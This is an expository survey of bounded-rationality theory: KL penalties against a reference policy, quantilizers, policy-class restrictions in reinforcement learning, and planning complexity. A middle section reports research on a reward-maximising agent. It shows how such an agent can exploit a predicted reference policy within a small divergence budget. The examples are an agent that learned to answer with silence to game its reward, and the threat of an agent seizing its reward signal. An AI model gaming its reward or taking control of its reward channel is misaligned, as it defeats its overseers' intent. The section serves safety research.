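Kosoy's exclusion and the limits in AIXI-tl either permit a policy or forbid it. Another approach permits every policy but penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy, which it could follow without further thought. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) proposed such a penalty as a model of limited resources. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) developed it into a theory of how an agent should choose when it cannot examine all its options.

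### The charge

The agent starts with a reference distribution $p_0$ over its options, which may be single actions or whole policies. It then picks the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $p_0$, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and each nat of divergence lowers the objective by $1/\beta$ units of utility. This penalty shrinks as $\beta$ grows, so a $\beta$ near zero keeps the agent close to $p_0$.

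*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best $p$. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero:

$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)} .$$

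Any other distribution falls short of this optimum by exactly $1/\beta$ times its divergence from $p$. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the same identity for decisions over many steps, with the divergences summed over the steps.

The derivation assumes that $p_0(x)$ is positive. If $p_0(x) = 0$, the charge for choosing $x$ is infinite, as it was for the lever that the reference policy never pulled. The agent then never chooses $x$, however large $\beta$ is.

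### Zero and one in a million

Suppose three options have utilities 0, 1 and 5. The reference distribution gives the first a probability of about 0.9, the second about 0.1, and the third either 0 or one in a million.

| Reference probability of third option | $\beta$ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| one in a million | 2 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.013 |
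| one in a million | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

Choosing the third option for certain in the last two rows incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty equals 6.9 units of utility, which is more than the option is worth. At $\beta = 10$ it is only 1.4 units, and the agent accepts it. If the reference probability is zero, no value of $\beta$ makes the penalty small enough to accept.

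Ortega and colleagues describe a perfectly rational agent as the limit of this theory when $\beta$ goes to infinity, which holds only if $p_0$ gives the best option nonzero probability. If $p_0$ gives the third option zero probability, the limiting agent earns 1, while a perfectly rational one would earn 5. The formula for $p$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $e^{\beta U}$ in place of the likelihood, so an option with zero probability under $p_0$ also has zero probability under $p$, just as a policy ruled out by a prior stays ruled out after updating.

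If the options are whole policies, this is Bayesian policy search again, except that the agent draws a policy from the reweighted distribution instead of taking the one with the most weight. Setting $p_0$ to zero on the slow policies therefore enforces a time budget here too. If $p_0$ instead gives probabilities for single actions, a zero rules out only one action after one history. A reference policy that gives every action positive probability rules out no policy over any finite number of steps.

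### Does divergence measure computation?

Ortega and colleagues derive the charge from a model of blind search, in which an agent draws options at random from a reference set until one lands in a target set. If each draw succeeds with probability $P$, the search takes $1/P$ draws on average. They require the cost of a search to depend continuously on $P$, to rise as $P$ falls, and to add up when the agent narrows the set in two stages. The only functions that meet these requirements are proportional to $\log(1/P)$, the logarithm of the expected number of draws. The Kullback–Leibler divergence appears when they apply this cost to a change from one distribution over options to another.

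An agent can also sample from the optimal distribution by rejection sampling. It draws an option $x$ from $p_0$ and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(x) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects $x$, it draws again. The accepted option follows the optimal distribution exactly, and the agent never has to list all its options or calculate $Z$.

This can save a lot of work. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. By direct calculation, an agent with $\beta = 10$ needs only about 19 draws there to reach an average utility of 0.89. Choosing among a billion policies with the same spread of utilities would take no more draws.

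The charge is still a poor guide to the number of draws. Because it is logarithmic, doubling the draws adds the same amount whether the agent goes from 10 to 20 or from a million to two million. It can also miss most of the work. For this sampling method,

$$\log(\text{expected draws}) = \text{divergence} + \beta\,(U^* - \text{average utility}) .$$

In the three-option example at $\beta = 2$, raising the third option's reference probability from zero to one in a million increases the divergence only from 0.41 to 0.52 nats. But the expected number of draws rises from 4.5 to about 13,000, because the agent now has to reject most draws of the ordinary options in case it draws the third one.

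Even a perfect count of draws would measure only the search for an option, not the computation needed to draw from $p_0$, evaluate each option, or run the policy the agent ends up with. An agent that follows the reference policy has zero divergence from it, even if that policy takes a century to compute each step.

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends the divergence as a proxy for any resource, arguing that using more of a resource must go with processing more information. But the divergence does not measure how hard a policy is to compute. Suppose an agent answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and its reference policy tosses a fair coin for each one. Always answering yes gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, per question. Answering every question correctly gives the same divergence, whether the questions are sums or unsolved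 problems in mathematics.

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown exactly how their constraints relate to the usual measures of time and memory. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* had already left this question to future work. Ortega and colleagues contrast their theory with bounded optimality, which limits the program directly.

Metalevel rationality faces the difficulty that deciding whether more thinking is worthwhile itself takes thought. Information-theoretic bounded rationality has a better answer to this, because the agent never makes that decision. It searches until something interrupts it, and *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) explains that the agent appears to be trading utility against divergence only to an outside observer.

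### Charging for the use of beliefs

In the coin-toss example, an agent incurs a penalty for always answering yes, even though doing so takes no thought. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reviews a theory that removes this oddity by penalizing an agent only for making its action depend on what it believes about the environment. A constant answer therefore incurs no penalty, but the penalty for an answer that varies with the question is still the same however long the answer takes to work out.

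The agent has a probability $\eta(e)$ for each environment $e$. It chooses a decision rule $\delta(a \mid e)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ if the environment is $e$. To act, it draws an environment from its beliefs and then an action from the rule. The best rule maximizes expected utility minus $\lambda$ times the mutual information between environment and action, which measures how strongly one depends on the other. It has a familiar form:

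$$\delta(a \mid e) \propto q(a)\, e^{U(e,a)/\lambda}, \qquad q(a) = \sum_e \eta(e)\,\delta(a \mid e) .$$

Here $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. The reference distribution $q$ is the average of the agent's own rule, so the designer does not have to supply it.

Suppose an agent facing the two levers believes, at odds of 16 to 1, that the left one is good. If information is free, the agent behaves like Thompson sampling and pulls right one time in 17. If information costs more than about 0.22 coins per nat, the best rule is to pull left every time. The charge makes the agent stop exploring once its beliefs favor one lever strongly enough.

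Their regret bound for bandits shows what limited capacity can cost. If the agent may use at most $R$ nats, its expected total regret over $T$ pulls of $n$ levers is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, T R} + T\sqrt{D(R)} ,$$

where $D(R)$ is the smallest average squared shortfall that $R$ nats allow. For the two levers and 1,000 pulls, the bound is about 26 coins if the agent can use all the information that matters, and about 424 if it can use none.

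These bounds concern lost reward, and the theory does not limit computation. It assumes the agent's beliefs are exact, however long they take to compute. Finding the decision rule also requires computation. In one simulation with three levers, the algorithm used 50,000 environments drawn from the agent's beliefs, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling needs one.

The same simulation shows that the algorithm may not find the best rule. When $\lambda$ was large, so that using information carried a heavy charge, the agent chose among the three levers almost at random. Always pulling the lever with the highest expected reward does better, and it carries no charge because it uses no information in this sense. The agent probably missed this rule because the algorithm starts from a uniform rule and changes it very little per round when $\lambda$ is large. Arumugam and colleagues caution that stating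 what an agent should optimize does not tell us how hard the optimum is to find.

### When the reference is a prediction

In practice, developers mainly use the divergence penalty to keep an agent's behaviour familiar. When they train language models by reinforcement learning, they often penalize divergence from a base model that has only learned to predict text. The reward is an imperfect measure of what they want, so they don't want the model to pursue it in ways no human writer would.

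Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this protection is weaker than it looks if the reference is only a prediction of a trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy never pulls the right-hand lever, but a predictor trained on its actions still gives that lever a probability of one in a million. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted policy. Training the predictor ensures only that the trusted policy has a small divergence from it, which doesn't guarantee that an agent close to the predictor is also close to the trusted policy.

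Their theorem covers an extreme case. The reference $\xi$ is a Bayesian mixture over all computable predictors, weighted by a universal prior and updated on a history that begins with the trusted policy's actions. The agent's utility $U$ is a computable function of its whole history, with values between 0 and 1, and the agent also uses $\xi$ to predict its environment. Let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time after history $h$. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy $\pi$ worth more than $v$ whose divergence from $\xi$ over the rest of its life, in bits, is less than

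$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d .$$

Here $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the mixture assigned to the history, and $d$ is a small constant.

The proof pairs every predictor in the mixture with a second one that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows $\pi$. The extra instructions lengthen the program by at most the sum above. If that sum is 100 bits, the second predictor has at least $2^{-100}$ times the prior weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so training data from before then doesn't change this ratio. The mixture therefore assigns a probability of at least $2^{-100}$ to following $\pi$, and the total penalty for switching to $\pi$ is at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, however many steps the agent goes on to take.

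An agent does not have to wait long for a suitable event. For example, reaching step one billion is unprecedented when it happens and takes very few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The reference therefore becomes safer only extremely slowly as training data increases.

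The result does not show that $\pi$ is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that nearly maximal reward often requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. The proof also needs a reference class with no time limit, because the second predictor has to search for a nearly optimal policy. A mixture of only fast programs might not contain that predictor, but a harmful policy that is both simple and fast to run would still receive weight in the same way.

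To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral was the reference and also played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its total divergence from the reference in each conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a middling reward every time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Another language model judged Mixtral's own conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues doubled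 the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably exploited a difference between Mixtral and the people it imitates. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple pattern within a small budget. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple, because the silence was simple for other reasons. The evidence also comes from only six trained agents.

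### Restoring the zeros

Replacing the divergence with another measure of distance can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the three-option example, $p_0$ gives the third option zero probability, so any finite limit on the divergence prevents the agent from choosing it. A limit of 0.05 on total variation distance would let the agent choose it 5% of the time.

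Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative reference that can again give some actions zero probability. This predictor keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give the right lever probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the left lever 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The predictor then gives the right lever 0 and the left lever 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is the probability of asking a human for help.

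The designer can make it as likely as desired that the set contains the true model of the trusted policy. When it does, this predictor never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does, so an agent diverges from the predictor at least as much as from the trusted policy. The predictor also gives zero probability to anything the trusted policy would never do. Its requests for help become less frequent as it learns. But computing the predictor is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it.

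Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also never chooses an option with zero reference probability, and it limits much more strictly how far tiny probabilities can be raised. It ranks the options by utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the reference probability, and draws from those in proportion to $p_0$. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the idea in *New paper* (2015), which illustrates the problem it addresses with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

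A quantilizer can raise a policy's probability by a factor of at most $1/q$, however high the policy's utility. Suppose a harmful policy has a reference probability of $2^{-100}$. An agent limited to a divergence of 6.9 nats can follow it about 10% of the time, because divergence is an average and the harmful policy contributes its 69 nats only in those cases. A quantilizer that keeps the best thousandth of the reference never exceeds 6.9 nats either, but it follows the harmful policy with a probability of at most about $10^{-27}$. It needs about 1,000 draws from the reference to find a policy, provided the utility threshold for the top thousandth is known. The same cap applies to good policies, so an excellent policy that the reference follows one time in a million gets a probability of at most one in a thousand.

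## Restricted policy classes in reinforcement-learning theory

Much of reinforcement-learning theory studies environments with a limited number of states, which makes them far simpler than most worlds in a universal prior. In these environments, theorists can prove how much computation it takes to find the best policy in a class, how many trials an agent needs to learn it, and how much more reward the agent could have received from the excluded policies.

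### Visible and hidden states

In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent always sees the state. Some best policy is then a simple table with one action for each state. With 100 states and 5 actions there are about $8 \times 10^{69}$ such tables, but nobody has to search through them. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, give the standard linear program, which in terms of rewards is

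$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, r_{sa} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s'a} = (1-\gamma)\mu_{s'} + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{sa} \ \text{ for every } s' .$$

Here $x_{sa}$ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r_{sa}$ is the reward for doing so, $\mu$ gives the starting probabilities, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The constraints make the time spent in each state equal the time that flows into it. With 100 states and 5 actions, the program has 500 unknowns and 100 equations, which a laptop can solve easily.

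In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent doesn't see the state, only an observation that depends on it. Two states may produce the same observation, so earlier observations can help to tell them apart. Planning takes polynomial time when the agent sees the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the agent doesn't see the state. Vlassis and colleagues note that no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon partially observed problem exactly.

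Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that there is probably no efficient way to run the best policy in every partially observed problem, even if the designer can prepare it with unlimited computation beforehand. A lookup table would be fast but far too large. A designer who needs a fast policy may therefore have to accept one that is not the best, which is a good reason to restrict the policy class.

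### When restriction makes the search harder

A memoryless policy acts on the current observation alone, so it is easy to run. But Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. According to *how hard is rl* (2018), his proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem. 3-SAT is the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition specifies values for up to three variables and holds if at least one variable has its specified value.

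For example, several examiners question an agent in turn. Each asks up to three yes-or-no questions and is satisfied as soon as the agent answers one the way he hopes. Two examiners may ask the same question and hope for opposite answers, but the agent sees only the question. It passes if it satisfies every examiner.

An agent with memory can count the questions, work out which examiner is asking, and give the answers that examiner wants. A deterministic memoryless agent has to answer a given question the same way every time, so its designer has to solve a 3-SAT problem to find answers that satisfy every examiner. Restricting the policy class therefore makes a trivial planning problem NP-hard.

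*Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reports that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to the best memoryless policy unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Allowing a little memory does not remove the difficulty. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with $k$ memory states is a memoryless policy in a larger problem, whose states pair each original state with a memory state. With 100 original states and 4 memory states, the larger problem has 400 states.

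Vlassis and colleagues study an even smaller class, in which the agent has no observations or memory and chooses from the same probabilities at every step. Their hardness proof essentially uses the following problem. An agent moves each day to any one of $n$ towns, each with three neighbours, and is fined if it stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring town. If there are more than four towns, an agent that can see where it is or remember its last move can avoid every fine.

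A blind agent does best by choosing uniformly at random from the largest set of towns in which no two are neighbours. If this set has 10 towns, the agent picks the same town twice in a row, and so pays a fine, on average one day in ten after the first. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard.

The blind problem may not be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In another family of examples, the best probabilities depend on the square roots of the costs in different states. Deciding whether a policy can meet a target then involves comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem not known to be in NP.

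If the blind agent must take the same action every time, the designer can find the best policy just by trying each action. Allowing the agent to randomise makes the search much harder, but letting it see the state makes the search easy again. Enlarging a policy class can therefore make it either harder or easier to search.

The class of all policies with short descriptions is the closest to a limit on program length. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that finding the best policy in this class over a finite horizon is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete. Even a correctly guessed policy would still have to be evaluated by summing over a vast number of possible outcomes. NP<sup>PP</sup> lies between NP and PSPACE, so the restriction probably makes the search easier in the worst case, but not enough to make it efficient.

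| Permitted policies | What the agent sees | Finding the best one |
|---|---|---|
| All | the state | polynomial time |
| All, over a finite horizon | an observation | PSPACE-complete |
| Those with short descriptions, over a finite horizon | an observation | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete |
| Deterministic, with a limited number of memory states | the state | NP-hard |
| Deterministic and memoryless | an observation | NP-complete |
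| The same probabilities at every step | nothing | NP-hard |
| The same action at every step | nothing | polynomial time |

These are worst cases, and a short memory can be almost enough when observations are informative. In the two-lever problem, each pull points to the good lever with probability 0.8. An agent that goes by the majority of its last 19 pulls picks the wrong lever about 0.16% of the time, so in the long run it loses about 0.001 coins per pull. Remembering about three more pulls roughly halves this loss.

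A similar result holds whenever different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different predictions of the next observation. The number of past steps a near-optimal policy needs to remember then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the horizon and the accuracy required. Searching for such a policy takes quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The examiners' problem doesn't meet this condition, because a question looks the same whoever asks it.

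### What forgetting loses

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example in which one bit of memory makes a large difference. Two states look identical to the agent, which has two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while B earns −1 and leaves it in place. In the second state, the roles of A and B are swapped.

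An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions. If it starts with the wrong one, it loses 1 on the first step and earns 1 on every step after that. An agent that always takes A gets stuck in the state where A is wrong.

A memoryless agent can also randomise. If it picks A with probability $p$, it spends a share $1-p$ of its time in the state where A is right, and earns $2p-1$ per step there on average. It spends the remaining share $p$ in the other state, earning $1-2p$. Its overall average is

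$$(1-p)(2p-1) + p(1-2p) = -(2p-1)^2 ,$$

which is never positive, so the best choice is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

| Policy | What it must remember | Long-run reward per step | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate A and B | one bit | 1 | at least 0.98 |
| Toss a fair coin | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always take A | nothing | −1 | at most −0.98 |

Tossing a coin has no regret against the best memoryless policy, but it earns 1 less per step than alternating. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 would multiply this loss by 1,000.

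States that look the same to the agent also undermine the usual way of improving a policy, which is to change the action in one state at a time. When the agent sees the state, improving the action in one state never lowers the value of another. Singh and colleagues give a problem with hidden states in which taking action A more often after one observation raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of a third. No memoryless policy in this problem is best from every starting point, so the designer has to decide which starting points matter most.

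In practice, memoryless policies lose more on some tasks than on others. Kaelbling (1996) mentions a task in which an agent looks for a printer and every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. But *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observed tasks, and that some standard learning methods often find good ones. It also proposes letting the agent write bits to an external memory, whose contents become part of its next observation. With one such bit, a memoryless policy can alternate between A and B.

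### Competing with the best policy in a class

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the transition probabilities and may have no hypothesis that describes them correctly. In agnostic learning, the agent assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do about as well as the best policy in a chosen class.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study this problem for repeated episodes of $H$ steps. They consider classes $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state. The agent must find a policy $\hat\pi$ with

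$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi} - \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The best policy of all need not belong to $\Pi$.

One method is to try every policy about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times and keep the one with the highest average reward. Another is to act at random and score each policy using only the episodes in which every action matched the policy's choice. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, each policy matches one episode in $A^H$ on average, so this takes roughly $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but the same episodes can be used to score every policy. For some classes, no method needs far fewer episodes than the better of these two unless the number of states is small.

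Other classes are much easier to learn. Jia and colleagues measure the difference by the spanning capacity, which counts the distinct situations that policies in the class can bring about:

$$\mathfrak{C}(\Pi) = \max_{h \le H}\, \max_{M}\, \big|\{(s,a) : \text{some } \pi \in \Pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ at step } h \text{ of } M\}\big| .$$

The inner maximum is over all deterministic environments $M$. The spanning capacity depends only on the policy class, and it never exceeds either the number of policies or $A^H$.

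Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, there are a million states at each step, and in every state the agent can carry on or turn off. The class contains one policy for each state, which turns off in that state and carries on everywhere else, so there are 20 million policies. In any deterministic environment, an agent that always carries on passes through only 20 states. Only the 20 policies that turn off in one of those states depart from this path, and each then carries on to the end. The policies therefore reach at most 21 state-action pairs at any step, and the spanning capacity is 21.

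This makes learning easy even when chance affects the transitions. The agent needs to run only 21 simple policies: one that always carries on, and 20 that each turn off at a different step, whatever the state. It can then use pieces of the resulting episodes to work out what each of the 20 million policies would have done.

The spanning capacity settles how many samples an agent needs if it has a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited. Jia and colleagues prove that the number of samples is at most of order

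$$\frac{H\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

and at least of order $\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)/\varepsilon^2 \cdot \log(1/\delta)$. For the upper bound, the agent samples a tree of possible episodes that branches only where policies in the class disagree, scores every policy on it, and averages over many trees. The lower bound comes from hiding a slightly better reward in one of the $\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)$ situations. An episode visits only one of them at the relevant step, so the agent has to check them one at a time.

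Limiting the computation each policy uses does not keep the spanning capacity low. The class of all policies that play a fixed list of 20 binary actions has a spanning capacity of $2^{20}$, about a million, even though each policy takes almost no computation to run. Conversely, a class of two policies has a spanning capacity of at most 2, however much computation they need to choose an action.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a world where a simple policy takes a very long time to learn. The agent types bits into a terminal and earns a reward only after typing the correct password. If the password has 20 bits, the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. The world has a short description, a wrong attempt does no lasting harm, and the correct policy is trivial to run. Kosoy uses the example to rule out regret bounds that grow only polynomially with the complexity of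 the world and the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

### Learning without a simulator

An agent without a simulator has to start each episode from the beginning. If transitions are deterministic, it can return to any state by repeating its actions, and the same bounds hold. If transitions are random, a small spanning capacity is no longer enough.

Jia and colleagues prove this with a world that contains $2^{2H}$ combination locks, one of which is chosen at random in each episode. In a small fraction of the locks, following the right policy for the whole episode raises the chance of a final reward from one half to three quarters. In the others, the agent's actions don't affect the reward. The states have scrambled labels, so the agent cannot tell when it has made a mistake or which kind of lock it is in. A simulator would let the agent try the same lock repeatedly,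 but without a simulator it almost never sees the same lock twice.

For episodes of length $H$ and accuracy $2^{-\sqrt{H}}$, they find a policy class that has spanning capacity $2^{O(\sqrt{H}\log H)}$ but takes at least $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes to learn. The number of episodes therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

They then identify an extra property that makes learning feasible again, which they call the sunflower property. A class has it if there is a small core of $K$ policies from which every other policy departs in only a limited way. Specifically, each policy has its own list of at most $D$ states, and any stretch of behaviour that avoids those states could also have come from a core policy. The agent can therefore learn about the whole class by running the core policies, as in the example with 20 million policies, and examining the listed states that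 it reaches often enough to matter. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the number of episodes is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H D^6\, \mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right) K^2 \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} .$$

Neither a small spanning capacity nor the sunflower property is sufficient on its own. Jia and colleagues leave open whether some other property of a policy class is both necessary and sufficient.

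These bounds limit the number of episodes, not the amount of computation. The size of the class appears only inside a logarithm, so a class of all 40-bit programs contributes a factor of about 28. But the agent still has to score about $10^{12}$ programs unless the class has structure that allows a shortcut. The algorithm for sunflower classes also needs the core and the lists of states, which Jia and colleagues suggest finding by trying every possibility.

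### Three versions of a bandit

Kosoy's bandit with a lever for every number between 0 and 1 shows how agnostic learning differs from learning with incomplete hypotheses. In the realizable version, $d+1$ pulls determine the whole payoff curve if it is a polynomial of degree at most $d$.

In the agnostic version, the payoffs can follow any pattern and the agent must still compete with the best lever. The policy class contains one policy for each lever, so its spanning capacity equals the number of levers and is infinite when there are infinitely many. If the payoffs follow $0.6 - (x-0.3)^2$ except at one lever that pays 1, the agent has essentially no chance of finding that lever.

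Kosoy calls the version with incomplete hypotheses quasi-realizable. In this version, the agent only has to match the highest value reached by any such polynomial that never exceeds the payoffs. That value is 0.6 in the example, because a continuous curve that reached the payoff of the single exceptional lever would exceed the payoffs of nearby levers.

Kosoy only conjectured that her algorithm for this version converges quickly, but a short argument supports the conjecture. The polynomials take values between 0 and 1, so Andrei Markov's inequality for polynomials limits their slope to $d^2$. Let $v$ be the peak the agent has to match. At each step, the agent finds the most optimistic polynomial consistent with its results and pulls the lever where that polynomial peaks. This peak is at least $v$. If an earlier lever gave a reward below $v - \varepsilon$, the polynomial must lie below that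 reward at the earlier lever. Its values at the two levers therefore differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the levers must be more than $\varepsilon/d^2$ apart.

The levers that fall short by more than $\varepsilon$ are therefore all at least that far apart, so only about $d^2/\varepsilon$ of them fit between 0 and 1. For $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent makes at most 40 such pulls, whatever the payoffs are.

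Incomplete hypotheses thus make learning feasible by lowering the target, as a small policy class does in agnostic learning, but they define the target by a claim about the world rather than by a set of policies the agent might follow. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still describes reinforcement learning without a true hypothesis as much less well understood than the corresponding prediction problem.

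### Irreversible actions

An agent that starts each episode afresh can recover from any mistake, but one with a single long life may not be able to. Kosoy calls an action a trap if it permanently lowers the value the agent can expect.

In a simple example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one of two actions leads permanently to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. If the reward is 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one, every policy has a regret of at least about 0.5 in one of the two environments, so no agent can learn both.

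Whether this counts as a failure to learn depends on how the designer divides the uncertainty into hypotheses. Kosoy points out that if a fair coin inside the world determines which action is good, there is only one environment. No policy can then do better than chance, so every policy has zero regret.

Since regret cannot vanish in such cases, the natural alternative is the Bayes-optimal policy, which does best on average under the prior. Even approximating this policy is NP-hard when there are traps. A variant of the examiners' problem shows why.

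An agent walks once down a corridor with 50 junctions and turns left or right at each. A treasure lies off the corridor. Under each of 200 equally likely hypotheses, any one of three particular turns leads to it (for example, left at junction 4, right at junction 17 or left at junction 30). The agent earns 1 at every step after it finds the treasure, but never earns anything if it reaches the end without finding it.

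If the agent knew which hypothesis was true, it would only have to make one of the three correct turns. Under uncertainty, its plan is a sequence of 50 turns, and the plan's value is essentially the fraction of hypotheses under which it finds the treasure. Deciding whether some sequence succeeds under all of them is a 3-SAT problem. There are about $10^{15}$ sequences, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

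Finding an approximately optimal policy is hard too. Random turns succeed with probability $7/8$, and a theorem by the computer scientist Johan Håstad implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably higher probability, even when some sequence of turns is certain to succeed. Nearly all the computation here goes into selecting the best policy, which takes almost no computation to run because it is only a list of 50 turns.

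Arumugam and Singh explain in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* that this computation arises because a Bayesian agent has to plan over pairs of a world state and a state of its own knowledge. In the corridor, its knowledge is the set of hypotheses it has not yet ruled out. With 10 hypotheses and 52 states, there are at most about 53,000 such pairs, which is a small planning problem. With 200 hypotheses, there could be more than $10^{60}$ sets of hypotheses alone.

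The hardness result therefore applies when the number of hypotheses grows with the size of the world, even if that number remains small compared with the number of possible worlds. So the result is compatible with Brunskill's claim, in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, that agents can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many problems with a finite set of possible worlds.

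Planning also becomes easier if the agent soon finds out which world it is in. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent is sure to know this, whatever policy it follows. From then on it can use the best policy for that world, so the difficult part of planning only has to cover the steps before then. But a single policy that never investigates can make the information horizon infinite. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering only a smaller class of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, which could reduce the computation needed for planning.

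### Posterior sampling

If every mistake is reversible, an agent can do nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy without computing it. Suppose the agent returns to the start whenever it reaches the end of the corridor. With Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, it draws one hypothesis and follows the best policy for it. If this does not lead to the treasure, the hypothesis is false and the agent draws another. It finds the treasure within 200 passes, or about 10,000 steps. An agent with an effective horizon of a million steps therefore loses at most about 1% of the attainable reward.

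Each draw in posterior sampling takes little computation, because the agent plans for a single known world. If the prior is an explicit list of small Markov decision processes without traps, the total computation is polynomial in the size of the list. Kosoy's essay *entropic regret i deterministic mdps* bounds the average regret of posterior sampling in terms of the prior's entropy, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. In the simplest setting, where the agent's actions do not affect which situation it faces next, ten situations, two actions and ten possible outcomes give up to $10^{20}$ deterministic hypotheses, but the entropy is at most about 46 nats.

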